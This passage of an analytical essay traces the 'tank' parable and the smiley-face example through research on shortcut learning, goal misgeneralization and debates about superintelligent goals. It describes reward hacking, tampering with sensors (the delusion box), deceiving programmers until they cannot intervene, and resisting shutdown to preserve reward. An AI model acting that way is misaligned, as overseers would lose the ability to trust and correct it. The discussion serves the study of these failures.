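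In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin emailed Yudkowsky that the story came from him. About fifty years earlier, he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where a speaker described a network trained to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin said that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the network had merely learned to tell bright from dim. He did not claim that anyone had checked this.

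The speaker may have been describing work that Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963 on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Their 1964 paper matches the story in some respects, including the number of pictures, but it reports no failure. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well enough that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports. An earlier report from the project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images, which would have prevented the shortcut Fredkin suspected.

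Branwen proposes that someone in the audience repeated Fredkin's question as if it were a finding, that secrecy kept Kanal and Randall from publishing an answer, and that Dreyfus later gave the story its lasting form. He concludes that the incident probably never happened. His reconstruction is plausible, but nothing he cites shows that Kanal or Randall attended Fredkin's meeting, and he admits finding their technical description somewhat opaque. The case against the usual version of the story is stronger, because in decades of retelling nobody seems to have named the researchers or produced a report of the failure.

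### What the argument loses without it

The 2008 argument doesn't depend on the tank story, because counting alone shows that many rules fit the same examples. But the story also seemed to be evidence that competent people, testing their work in the standard way, had been fooled like this in practice. Without such evidence, the argument shows that the failure is possible, but not whether a designer is likely to encounter it.

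Branwen thinks people should stop telling the story even as a parable, partly because it exaggerates *dataset bias*, in which training data differ systematically from the cases a system is later used on. He argues that a modern image classifier would be unlikely to fail by relying on brightness, because its trainers routinely brighten, darken and crop copies of the training pictures. They also usually start from a network that has already learned from a million varied photographs, and they can plot which parts of an image influence the answer. He cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros in which a classifier for cars scored 57 per cent on pictures from the collection it was trained on and 36 per cent on cars from another collection. Despite this large drop, the classifier had still learned something about cars.

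His other complaint is that the story distracts from wrongly specified goals, which he considers more dangerous. One of his examples is a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner rewarded it for speed and penalised it for triggering its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on its back. More data about the room would not have helped, and a better learning algorithm would have found the trick sooner. Dataset bias, by contrast, tends to limit itself in a system that keeps learning, because each mistake supplies a new counterexample.

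This contrast holds for most uses of a classifier, but not for Hibbard's machine. The machine's reward is the classifier's output, so a bias in the training pictures becomes a wrongly specified goal, and nothing in the 2001 design would detect or correct the resulting mistakes.

### Bubbles, hospitals and snow

Branwen's list of real cases includes one very close to the tank story. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, ran a project on recognising insects in which student workers photographed 54 classes of specimen in alcohol. They worked through one box at a time, each holding a single class, and the bubbles that formed in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier performed surprisingly well, but a map of its sensitivity to each part of the image showed that it relied on the bubbles rather than the insects.

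Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) provide much fuller evidence in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, a study of 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2 per cent of those from NIH and 1.0 per cent from Indiana. A network could therefore do well on a mixture of Mount Sinai and NIH images by identifying which hospital each one came from.

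The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on both hospitals' images scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The combined score can exceed both because many comparisons in the mixture pair a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and the network can rank those correctly just by identifying the hospital. A rule that ignored the X-ray and used only the hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the mixture.

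To test this explanation directly, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had the same overall rate of pneumonia, 5 per cent, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. Their preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), gives these results:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC on Indiana images |
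|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not predict the diagnosis, the network did equally well inside and outside the hospitals that supplied its training data. The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the network scored in the internal test, while its score at Indiana was lower in every unbalanced set. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, but the gap between internal and external scores was statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets.

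A separate network trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, since most regions of an image were each enough to identify the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network could also tell emergency patients from ward patients with no errors. Zech and colleagues discovered only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that one department's images were stored with inverted colours.

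Unlike the network in the tank story, these networks still did better than chance when the source changed. In two of the five comparisons between ordinary internal and external tests, the researchers found no significant drop in performance. More worryingly, the networks that relied most on the hospital scored highest on the internal test.

A similar reversal occurred with text classifiers trained on newsgroup postings. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) compared a classifier trained on the original postings with one trained after they had removed many words that would not help classify other texts. The first scored higher on the standard test (94.0 per cent to 88.6), so anyone choosing by that test would have picked it. But it scored lower on a separate set of texts about religion (57.3 per cent to 69.0).

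The same paper contains a better-known example, a classifier that told wolves from huskies. The researchers made it faulty on purpose, though people sometimes retell the story as an accident. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers then showed ten of its answers, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which parts of each picture had determined the answer, only three still trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The experiment suggests that trained people can miss such a fault when they see only a classifier's answers, and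 that tools for inspecting the classifier can help. It is not evidence of how often such faults arise by accident.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many such cases and defines a *shortcut* as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Networks that learned from cows on grass have failed to recognise cows on a beach, and networks have labelled a picture of a cat as an elephant when it had the texture of elephant skin. Networks have also classified abstract patterns as guitars with high confidence, which is closer than the tank story to Yudkowsky's worry about tiny smiley faces. Animals take shortcuts too, as when rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls were found to be smelling the paint.

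In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task using the object's shape, its position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned position, and it dropped to random guessing when the objects moved. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors all over an image, could not have taken that shortcut. A network's design can therefore rule out a shortcut that the training examples allow, but only if the designers know which one to block.

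### An agent that ran past the coin

These systems only label things, whereas Yudkowsky's argument concerns a machine that acts. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents in simple video games. In one game, CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, and then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

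The agent sometimes picked up the coin on the way, so a simple count of coins can be misleading. A later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), found that an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent had learned to "run to the right" or to "run to the wall at the end". Their agent had two learned parts: an actor that chooses moves, and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from a given position. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it in all 114 trials. The same training had therefore led the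 actor to substitute running right for reaching the coin, and the critic to substitute reaching the wall.

In another game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. That was a mistake only if its trainers cared about shape rather than colour, and the training had not distinguished between the two.

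*Goal misgeneralisation* is the name for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its trainers rewarded. Langosco and colleagues give a formal test. Let τ be the path an agent takes. Let *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) be the probability of that path averaged over the goals an agent might be pursuing, and *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ) its probability averaged over mechanical rules that respond to the surroundings without any goal. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation and, on average,

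**p<sub>agt</sub>(τ) > p<sub>dev</sub>(τ)**

They tried this on paths they had constructed themselves in a 20-by-20 grid. The test gave a probability above 0.999 that an agent with a goal had produced the paths leading efficiently to the goal's former location, and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

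A skilful agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than a broken one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place and achieved nothing. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed the partner competently around the obstacles and kept losing points, even though it could observe the losses. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so its skill made the result worse.

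An agent can also cause the change that exposes its fault. In another game, Shah and colleagues trained an agent that collects apples for reward and picks up shields against monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so shields were useful. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. This is a small example of a step in Yudkowsky's argument, that a capable machine can create situations unlike any it was trained on.

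The CoinRun agents failed to earn a reward that was correct throughout, whereas Hibbard's machine, in the smiley-face scenario, succeeds in earning a reward that is wrong. Hibbard's design could fail in either way, because both the classifier and the agent it rewards have to learn. Even if the classifier learns the right category, the agent may come to pursue something that merely accompanied smiles during training. This possibility weakens the claim that the machine will make smiley faces in particular, but it gives no more reason to expect that the machine will do what its trainers wanted.

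### More data or different data

Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2020 that enlarging a dataset does not by itself remove shortcuts, because large datasets contain systematic biases too. Branwen is more optimistic, arguing that a trick that works for one kind of picture rarely works for a thousand kinds, so training on many tasks gradually eliminates such tricks. The experiments with agents suggest that both are partly right. In CoinRun, training on 100,000 varied levels did not prevent the failure, because the coin's position was the same in all of them. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the levels made the failure much rarer. The agent trained on shields and apples also behaved well once its training episodes were long enough to include periods without monsters.

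A little variety in the training data does not always prevent this failure. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then gradually enlarged the region where it might appear. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, though location had already become unreliable. Large models can fail this way too. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion adjustable numbers, ten worked examples of evaluating an expression, each including questions about two unknown quantities. When they then gave it a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it responded with a question about the value of 6. These experiments are several years old and do not measure how often the far more capable models of 2026 make comparable mistakes.

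In each successful repair, the researchers already knew which feature had misled the agent. Dietterich's more general lesson from his insects was that researchers should always randomise, even when they don't know what they are controlling for. If his students had photographed the specimens in random order, the bubbles would have stopped predicting the class, whether or not anyone had noticed them. Randomising would also help with pictures of smiles, by breaking accidental links between smiles and a particular camera, room or time of day. But it can only break links among things that can be photographed, and no molecular smiley faces exist yet when Hibbard's trainers collect their pictures.

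## 2006 to 2015: the dispute over whether a superintelligence could make such a mistake

When Hibbard read the draft chapter in 2006, he objected that its example contradicted itself, because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. He accused Yudkowsky of preferring "drama over reason". Other critics have repeated versions of the objection ever since.

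Much of the dispute comes from treating three claims about a machine that fills the world with smiley faces as one, although an argument that settles one may not settle the others. The machine might mistake the faces for happy people. It might classify them correctly and know that nobody is happy, but make them anyway because its goal is something other than happiness. Or it might start with a bad goal and correct it once it understood people well enough to see what they had wanted.

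### The charge of inconsistency

In his email of 15 June 2006, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he thought reinforcement learning must lead to a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness, their word for a powerful machine's being safe and good for people. Hibbard argued that the tank network was a failure of intelligence and too primitive to threaten anyone. The smiley-face machine, he wrote, succeeded at everything except recognising people, where it failed absurdly. He added that if reinforcement learning could never produce intelligence, the question of friendliness did not arise, because an unintelligent machine is no threat.

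Yudkowsky thought that reinforcement learning was inadequate for intelligence. He also complained that Hibbard could answer any criticism by appealing to some unspecified "different algorithm". Hibbard replied that reinforcement learning is the statement of a problem that many algorithms can solve. His examples included evolution, where survival is the reward for a mutation, and science, where successful prediction is the reward for a theory. A critic would therefore have to find a fault in the whole framework. A definition this broad is hard to refute, but it also guarantees very little. If the framework covers evolution, it covers learners with all sorts of biases, and something else has to explain why a particular machine would learn the category its trainers intended.

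Hibbard based his explanation on human consensus. He argued that people could not understand one another unless they classified most things the same way, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things as they do. Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence alone could not remove the apparent stupidity of the example, and Hibbard asked in response whether intelligence does not do exactly that.

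Hibbard has the stronger argument about misclassification. A machine that could take over a galaxy against human resistance would have to predict what people do, which it could hardly do without knowing what they call a person. But the contradiction he saw depends on treating every part of the machine as equally intelligent. In his 2001 design, the reward comes from a classifier trained earlier, and making the machine more intelligent later does not repair that classifier. Similarly, a company's cleverest salesman may see what is wrong with a bonus formula written before he arrived, but the company still pays him according to that formula.

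Hibbard replied to this too, arguing that engineers able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human. Perhaps they could, but they would have to establish its accuracy on cases they could present to it. The charge of inconsistency is stronger when the attack is on the 2004 design, whose recogniser keeps learning as the machine grows, though Yudkowsky's objection about the chirping speakers still applies to that design.

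The two men also held the design to different standards. Hibbard did not believe anyone could prove a machine would stay friendly forever, so he thought making friendliness "more likely" was about the best a designer could do. He understood Yudkowsky to require a proof that the design would never violate certain conditions. One conceivable disaster is a much more serious objection for someone who wants a proof than for someone comparing odds. Neither man estimated the odds. Yudkowsky dismissed Hibbard's safeguards, such as the extra weight on unhappiness, as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

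Hibbard and Yudkowsky never agreed on which text was fair to criticise. Hibbard asked to be quoted from his 2004 paper, since he had repudiated the hard-wiring he proposed in 2001. Yudkowsky kept the 2001 passage because he thought outsiders would find it clearer, but offered to add a footnote about the newer design with a link to Hibbard's reply.

### Legg's objection and a better example

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, commented under *Magical Categories* in 2008. He agreed that rewarding a machine for happy faces was a bad idea, because the goal was too shallow to capture what its designers meant. But he thought that a key to intelligence, and perhaps the key, was the ability to form reliable deep abstractions, general concepts that sum up many particular cases and hold good in new ones. He argued that this followed from the formal measure of intelligence that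 he and Marcus Hutter had proposed:

**Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub>(π)**

Here π is an agent, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ that gives out rewards. *V<sub>μ</sub>*(π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and *K(μ)* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so simpler environments count for more. To score highly, an agent has to do well in a huge variety of environments, which it could hardly do without abstractions that carry over from one to another.

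Legg wrote that a superintelligence is "not that stupid" and would be able to tell smiling faces from happy people. He concluded that it might still turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal, but not because it had confused the two.

His own formula supports both parts of that conclusion. Some of the environments in the sum reward smile shapes and others reward happy people, so an agent must be able to distinguish the two to do well in both kinds of environment. However, the sum does not favour either kind of reward. The formula measures how well an agent obtains whatever rewards it meets, so an agent can score very highly and still have a worthless goal.

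Yudkowsky repeated that telling the cases apart was not the issue. A superintelligence would know that the smile of someone with severe burns to half the face is also unusual, but knowing this would not determine whether the smile counted. One thing can also fall under several deep abstractions. An apple is a red object, a product of evolution and an economic good. He then used Legg's point against Hibbard. If the machine never confuses smiling faces with happiness, and it is rewarded for smiling faces, it will keep pursuing the faces. This is his best answer, because the 2001 design still has a problem even if everything Legg said about intelligence is right.

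Another reader accepted Yudkowsky's general point but called the smiley faces "one of the stupidest possible examples", much less plausible than the tanks. He suggested a machine that spikes the water supply with something like soma, the drug that keeps people content in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. This example has the advantage of not requiring a superintelligence to be confused about anything, since the machine would be right that the people were content.

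But the drug, like Yudkowsky's "euphoride" of 2003, is an example of a badly chosen goal, and Hibbard could answer it by improving his definition of happiness. Yudkowsky's post was about a different question, whether labelled pictures would teach a machine the goal its designers had chosen.

### Knowing what people meant

*The genie knows, but doesn't care*, a 2013 essay by the writer Rob Bensinger, is the best-known formulation of this side of the argument. It argues that a superintelligence could understand perfectly well what someone meant and still not pursue it, because its code gives it a different goal. Bensinger imagines asking such a machine to fulfil his values, with horrible results. The disaster can seem impossible, because a machine too stupid to understand him or too weak to do as he asked would not be a superintelligence, and if it hated him, someone must have built it to.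 These explanations leave out a machine that understands him but has a different goal.

Bensinger objected to the idea of telling the machine to do what people mean. He distinguished the *seed AI*, the first program able to improve itself, from the superintelligence that it eventually becomes. The programmers have to write the seed's goal before there is a superintelligence to consult, when neither they nor the seed understand human values in any detail. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, Bensinger wrote that the seed needs only to be a competent programmer, and may be no better at ethics than people are. Some later version will understand what the programmers wanted, but by then it may be too powerful for them to change, and it will have no motive to change itself.

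A critic in the same comments denied that a machine could have one ability without the other. "If it's too dumb to solve it, it's too dumb to be a menace", the critic wrote, and if it is clever enough to be a menace, it can work out morality as well. The critic argued that people become decent without any formal theory of ethics. Nobody expects programmers to put every dictionary into a machine before it can learn a language, and the critic saw no reason to treat ethics differently. On this view, designers create the problem when they isolate the goal from everything else the machine learns. *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, by the computer scientist Alan Bundy (2016), similarly argues that machines that are too dumb can endanger individuals, but not humanity.

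Bensinger replied that telling designers to let the machine learn the right values only restates their task, because they have to make what it learns about values change what it pursues. He quoted Yudkowsky's comparison with animals that grow thicker fur in the cold. Cold alone does not produce the fur. Such an animal needs more genetic machinery than one that is always furry, because it also needs a way to sense cold and a link from that sensor to hair growth. Likewise, a kind upbringing works on children because they already have what it takes to respond to it. He also doubted that ordinary decency would be enough, since people would need much more of it to rule the world safely than to go to the grocery store without attacking anyone.

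Removing the wall brings the same risk as Hibbard's 2004 design, that the machine will change its definition to something easy to satisfy. Another commenter imagined it redefining "happy" as a counter that always goes up. The critic thought such a machine would merely be useless. That conclusion seems premature, since a machine that acts to keep its counter rising might also act to stop people from switching it off.

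Bensinger is right in his central point that knowing what people want does not by itself make a person or machine pursue it. The argument therefore favours Yudkowsky's side on whether a machine could classify correctly and still have a different goal, but it does not show that the goal will be wrong. If a machine already understood people before its designers settled its final goal, they could try to define the goal in terms of that understanding. Language models have since made this order of events much more realistic.

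Bensinger expected the unfavourable order for three reasons. Far more people were working on intelligence than on friendliness. Intelligence is useful for nearly any purpose, so nearly every developer wants it. A developer can also improve intelligence in small steps and check each one, whereas nobody has a reliable way of marking answers to ethical dilemmas. These were judgements made in 2013 about how research would go, and they could be wrong without affecting the distinction between knowing and caring.

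### From "make us smile" to "make us happy"

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the failure *perverse instantiation*, in which a machine achieves its stated goal in a way that defeats the purpose of the people who stated it. He illustrated it with a series of goals very close to Hibbard's.

| Goal | Unintended solution | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "Make us smile" | Paralyse the muscles of human faces into permanent smiles | Other ways to force a smile, if the designers forbid this one |
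| "Make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles" | Stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles | Whether any facial expression is a suitable goal |
| "Make us happy" | Implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres | Whether people meant only pleasure by happiness |

The machine selects the unintended solution because it achieves the goal more fully: a face paralysed in a smile smiles all day, while an amused person smiles only now and then. The extra clause in the second goal rules out one way of producing smiles, so the machine uses the next most effective one.

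Bostrom then replaced facial expressions with happiness as the goal, and supposed that programmers had given the machine a correct representation of happiness, a hard problem that he left to a later chapter. The electrodes therefore involve no misclassification, but they are not the most efficient solution. The machine might copy human minds into computers, give them the digital equivalent of a drug, and replay a recorded minute of ecstasy for ever on fast hardware. If the copies counted as "us", this would produce far more happiness than electrodes could.

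Bostrom expected readers to object that a superintelligence must know that nobody meant this. He agreed that it might, but argued that its final goal would be to make people happy, not to do what its programmers meant. Their intentions would matter to it only as information it could use to achieve that goal. For example, it might find out what they wanted so that it could pretend to want the same thing until they could no longer stop it. Adding a conscience would not necessarily help, because a machine whose goal was to avoid pangs of conscience could remove whatever part of itself produced them.

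Yudkowsky had earlier considered giving the user a veto. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which resets time until events score well on a function chosen by its user. It has a regret button, and every function gives an enormous penalty to any future in which someone presses it. The user is reaching for the button when a burning beam falls and kills him. That future scores very well because the penalty applies to pressing the button, not to regret itself. A veto is therefore another signal that a powerful optimiser can suppress without satisfying the user.

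These examples are strong evidence against patching a simple goal one loophole at a time, but weaker evidence about designs that do not begin with a simple goal. Bostrom presented them only as illustrations. Whether an outcome seems perverse also depends on the values of the people who stated the goal. Someone who believes that pleasure is the only good will find it hard to object to the electrodes, except on the grounds that they are inefficient.

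### Loosemore's objection

Richard Loosemore, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), went further than Hibbard and Legg and argued that machines like these could not function. His title alludes to a 2012 remark by the psychologist Gary Marcus that a computer programmed to maximise pleasure might consign everyone to "an intravenous dopamine drip". Loosemore quoted the remark in a version for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He called Yudkowsky's machine the Smiley Tiling Berserker. He noted that most people would take it as a sign of insanity if a human proposed to rewire everyone's brain by force to make them happy, yet the same plan from a machine was supposed to be consistent with superintelligence.

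Loosemore's main argument starts from the premise that an intelligent machine with limited resources knows its reasoning can go wrong. It also has overwhelming evidence that the plan to drug everyone, or to cover the world in smileys, results from an error, because the people who wrote the goal are telling it so. In the scenarios, it carries out the plan anyway. Loosemore concluded that its design must include what he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, which makes it treat its conclusions as beyond question even though it knows they are fallible. He argued that a machine with such a basic contradiction would have made similar errors throughout its development, and could never have become intelligent enough to be dangerous. If it came close, it would notice the contradiction and recommend a redesign.

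He blamed the tradition of imagining machines that store their goals as statements, derive plans from them and maximise a utility function. His alternative was a system in which many weak constraints jointly determine the result, much as in a neural network, so that sanity checks make up nearly all of its thinking. He observed that nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical type, whereas about seven billion humans were already examples of the other type.

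Loosemore also defended a safeguard that Yudkowsky had considered, code that makes the machine check with the programmers whenever a plan seems to depart from their intentions. Yudkowsky worried that the machine might rewire the programmers to make them approve. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to check before it acts would not check before the rewiring. He argued that it would skip the check only if it ranked efficiency above checking, and that designers could easily rank efficiency lower.

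He is right about the order of priorities, and the reply refutes the crudest version of the story, but it works less well against subtler influence. A machine can change the programmers' answer by choosing what to tell them or when to ask, and it will check with them first only if it classifies these choices as interference. The designers would have to teach it to distinguish honest explanation from manipulation, and manipulation is another category with many unforeseen borderline cases.

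When Loosemore's essay appeared on LessWrong, readers attacked the doctrine itself. In the discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, one reader answered no and argued that the machine in Yudkowsky's scenario revises its beliefs like any good reasoner. It believes that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake, but that belief does not affect what it is trying to achieve. Another reader suggested that Loosemore's real target was "value infallibility". If a machine's goal is to make human brain chemistry resemble a particular sample, appeals to true happiness or human rights do not show that it has misread the goal, because they are not about brain chemistry.

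Loosemore answered that the doctrine was only his label for behaviour his opponents themselves described, in which the machine keeps to its literal goal despite massive evidence that the result is absurd. He said that the researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that most advanced AI systems would seek resources and protect themselves, had readily accepted that such machines embodied the doctrine.

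The readers had the stronger case here, because observations can refute beliefs but not goals. A machine that wrongly believes a bridge can hold ten tonnes will learn otherwise when the bridge collapses, but a reward for smile shapes makes no prediction that could turn out false. Pursuing smile shapes would contradict the machine's goal only if that goal already included serving the purpose for which people gave it. A bad goal also need not impair a machine's other abilities. The game-playing agents that ran past the coin were still good at avoiding obstacles, although they are a very modest example.

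Later in the same discussion, Loosemore conceded that certain kinds of planning mechanism "absolutely" would produce the behaviour he had criticised. This did not worry him, because he thought a machine built on them would behave too incoherently to learn to outwit humanity. The concession changed his argument from one about logic to a forecast about which designs can grow powerful. Some readers accused him of defining superintelligence so as to exclude any machine that would make the mistake. Loosemore replied that the accusation fails if there are substantive grounds for distinguishing two categories of machine. That is fair, but the grounds would have to include evidence that single-minded designs do not scale, and in 2015 nobody had much evidence either way.

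The discussion also clarified that a machine has a reason to revise a subordinate goal when pursuing it no longer serves a higher goal. To revise its highest goal as mistaken, the machine would need a still higher commitment to getting its goals right. Loosemore suggested making friendliness subordinate to a long, deliberately vague statement that included a warning against going to extremes. A reader commented that this came close to telling the machine to "do it right". Loosemore himself preferred to give no goal special status and to rely on large numbers of constraints.

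Self-correction is therefore possible, and Loosemore rightly insisted that designers can build it in. His opponents are also right that a machine won't necessarily correct itself just because it is intelligent. In a comment on Loosemore's essay, one of them added that a designer could probably guard against any particular disaster on the list, but nobody could expect to think of them all in advance.

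### The objection in 2026

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, cites both Hibbard and Loosemore for the view that reducing happiness to a number of smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence. His version of the scenario makes that view more attractive than it should be. In it, the machine sets out to increase happiness, notices that happy people tend to smile, and adopts the number of smiling faces as its measure of success. That would be a foolish mistake, but in Yudkowsky's original the designers choose the measure and the machine merely scores well on it.

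Heylighen mainly argues against the *orthogonality thesis*, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any goal. He argues that intelligence needs values to work at all. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces around 30<sup>60</sup>, or 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10<sup>2,000</sup> possible versions. No computer can examine so many possibilities, so an intelligent system must ignore nearly all of them and attend to what is relevant. Animals use evolved values such as pain and curiosity to pick out what is relevant. Language models learn from human writing which continuations are plausible, and Heylighen argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge, because writers mostly propose things that their readers would accept.

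Heylighen applies this to Bostrom's other famous example, a machine that maximises paperclip production. Someone who asks a language model to design a paperclip factory will get advice on machinery and materials. Heylighen says there is zero probability that the model would suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in human writing would make that a sensible next step, except perhaps discussions of Bostrom's thought experiment.

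This is a better argument than Hibbard's appeal to consensus, because it describes how a system's knowledge of people could also shape its actions. Still, it looks doubtful that a system that needs a sense of relevance must get it from human values. Chess programs also avoid examining 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, by learning to judge which positions are likely to lead to a win, their only goal. A machine could similarly learn which situations tend to lead to more smile shapes, and ignore the rest. Its own goal could provide the sense of relevance it needs as well as human values could.

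Heylighen's paper also contains examples that are hard to reconcile with his confidence. He accepts that a model trying to save its user from being fired might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and he relies on further training to prevent this. That training would be unnecessary if the values in human writing ruled out every unacceptable step. He also concedes that *reward hacking*, in which learning systems exploit loopholes in the measure they are rewarded by, is a real problem. He says that forcing a language model to maximise one strict measure would invite the shortcuts that such stories describe, though he thinks the resulting system would be too inflexible to threaten humanity.

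Hibbard's machine has such a measure, and he was drawn to reinforcement learning because it separates motives from means. Heylighen thinks this separation makes a system brittle and prone to exploiting loopholes. His argument may give some reassurance about machines that learn their values and knowledge together from human writing, but it counts against the design Hibbard was defending.

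## From 2011: goals about the camera and goals about the world

If a machine's reward depends on the camera image, it has a reason to tamper with its sensors even if it never mistakes a drawing for a person. Holding a photograph of a smiling woman up to the lens produces the same reward as the woman herself, even if the machine correctly identifies it as a photograph.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out which kinds of agent would take such an opportunity. They divided an agent's surroundings into an inner environment, where events really happen, and a *delusion box*, which is any mechanism that lets the agent alter its own observations. If *e<sub>t</sub>* is what the inner environment sends out at step *t*, the agent receives

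**o<sub>t</sub> = d<sub>t</sub>(e<sub>t</sub>)**

where *d<sub>t</sub>* is a program that the agent supplies as part of its action. At first the program passes everything through unchanged. For Hibbard's machine, *e<sub>t</sub>* would be the view of the room, and *d<sub>t</sub>* could be anything from a clean lens to a recording in the cable.

A reinforcement learner receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of what it observes, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It only has to be confident enough that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it gives to that, and *r̄* the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P·r̄* + (1 − *P*), because even in a world without a box no reward can exceed 1. The agent will therefore use the box no later than when

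**P > 1/(2 − r̄)**

If the average reward for honest work is 0.6, the agent switches by the time it is about 71 per cent sure of the box, and if the average is 0.9, it switches by the time it is about 91 per cent sure. A higher reward for honest work can delay the switch, but Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as sure as it needs to be.

They found the same weakness in two agents that have no reward signal. An agent with a goal defined by what it observes can use the box to produce the right observations sooner than it could achieve the goal. An agent whose goal is to predict its observations can make the box show something easy to predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because the box blocks its view of the inner environment, which it could still learn about. This is little help to a designer who wants a machine to serve people,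 since a machine designed only to gain knowledge may take resources from them to get it.

Ring and Orseau give a reason to doubt that a machine that has taped a photograph over its lens would be harmless. In the latter part of their paper, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. They consider a simple case in which the code either stays as it is or is replaced by a "simpleton" that always sets the box to zero. A reinforcement learner then receives full reward for exactly as long as its code survives, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is survival. It can still see threats clearly, including someone coming to take the photograph down, because it needs to falsify only its reward.

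These results concern idealised agents that no real computer could run, and Ring and Orseau offered "statements" and "arguments" in place of theorems and proofs. They also assumed that the agent can alter its inputs, which might be difficult for a real machine. But the core argument is simple enough to hold despite these qualifications. *Delusion Box*, a glossary entry, credits Yudkowsky with a similar earlier argument about AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an optimal reinforcement learner.

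### A utility function computed on a model

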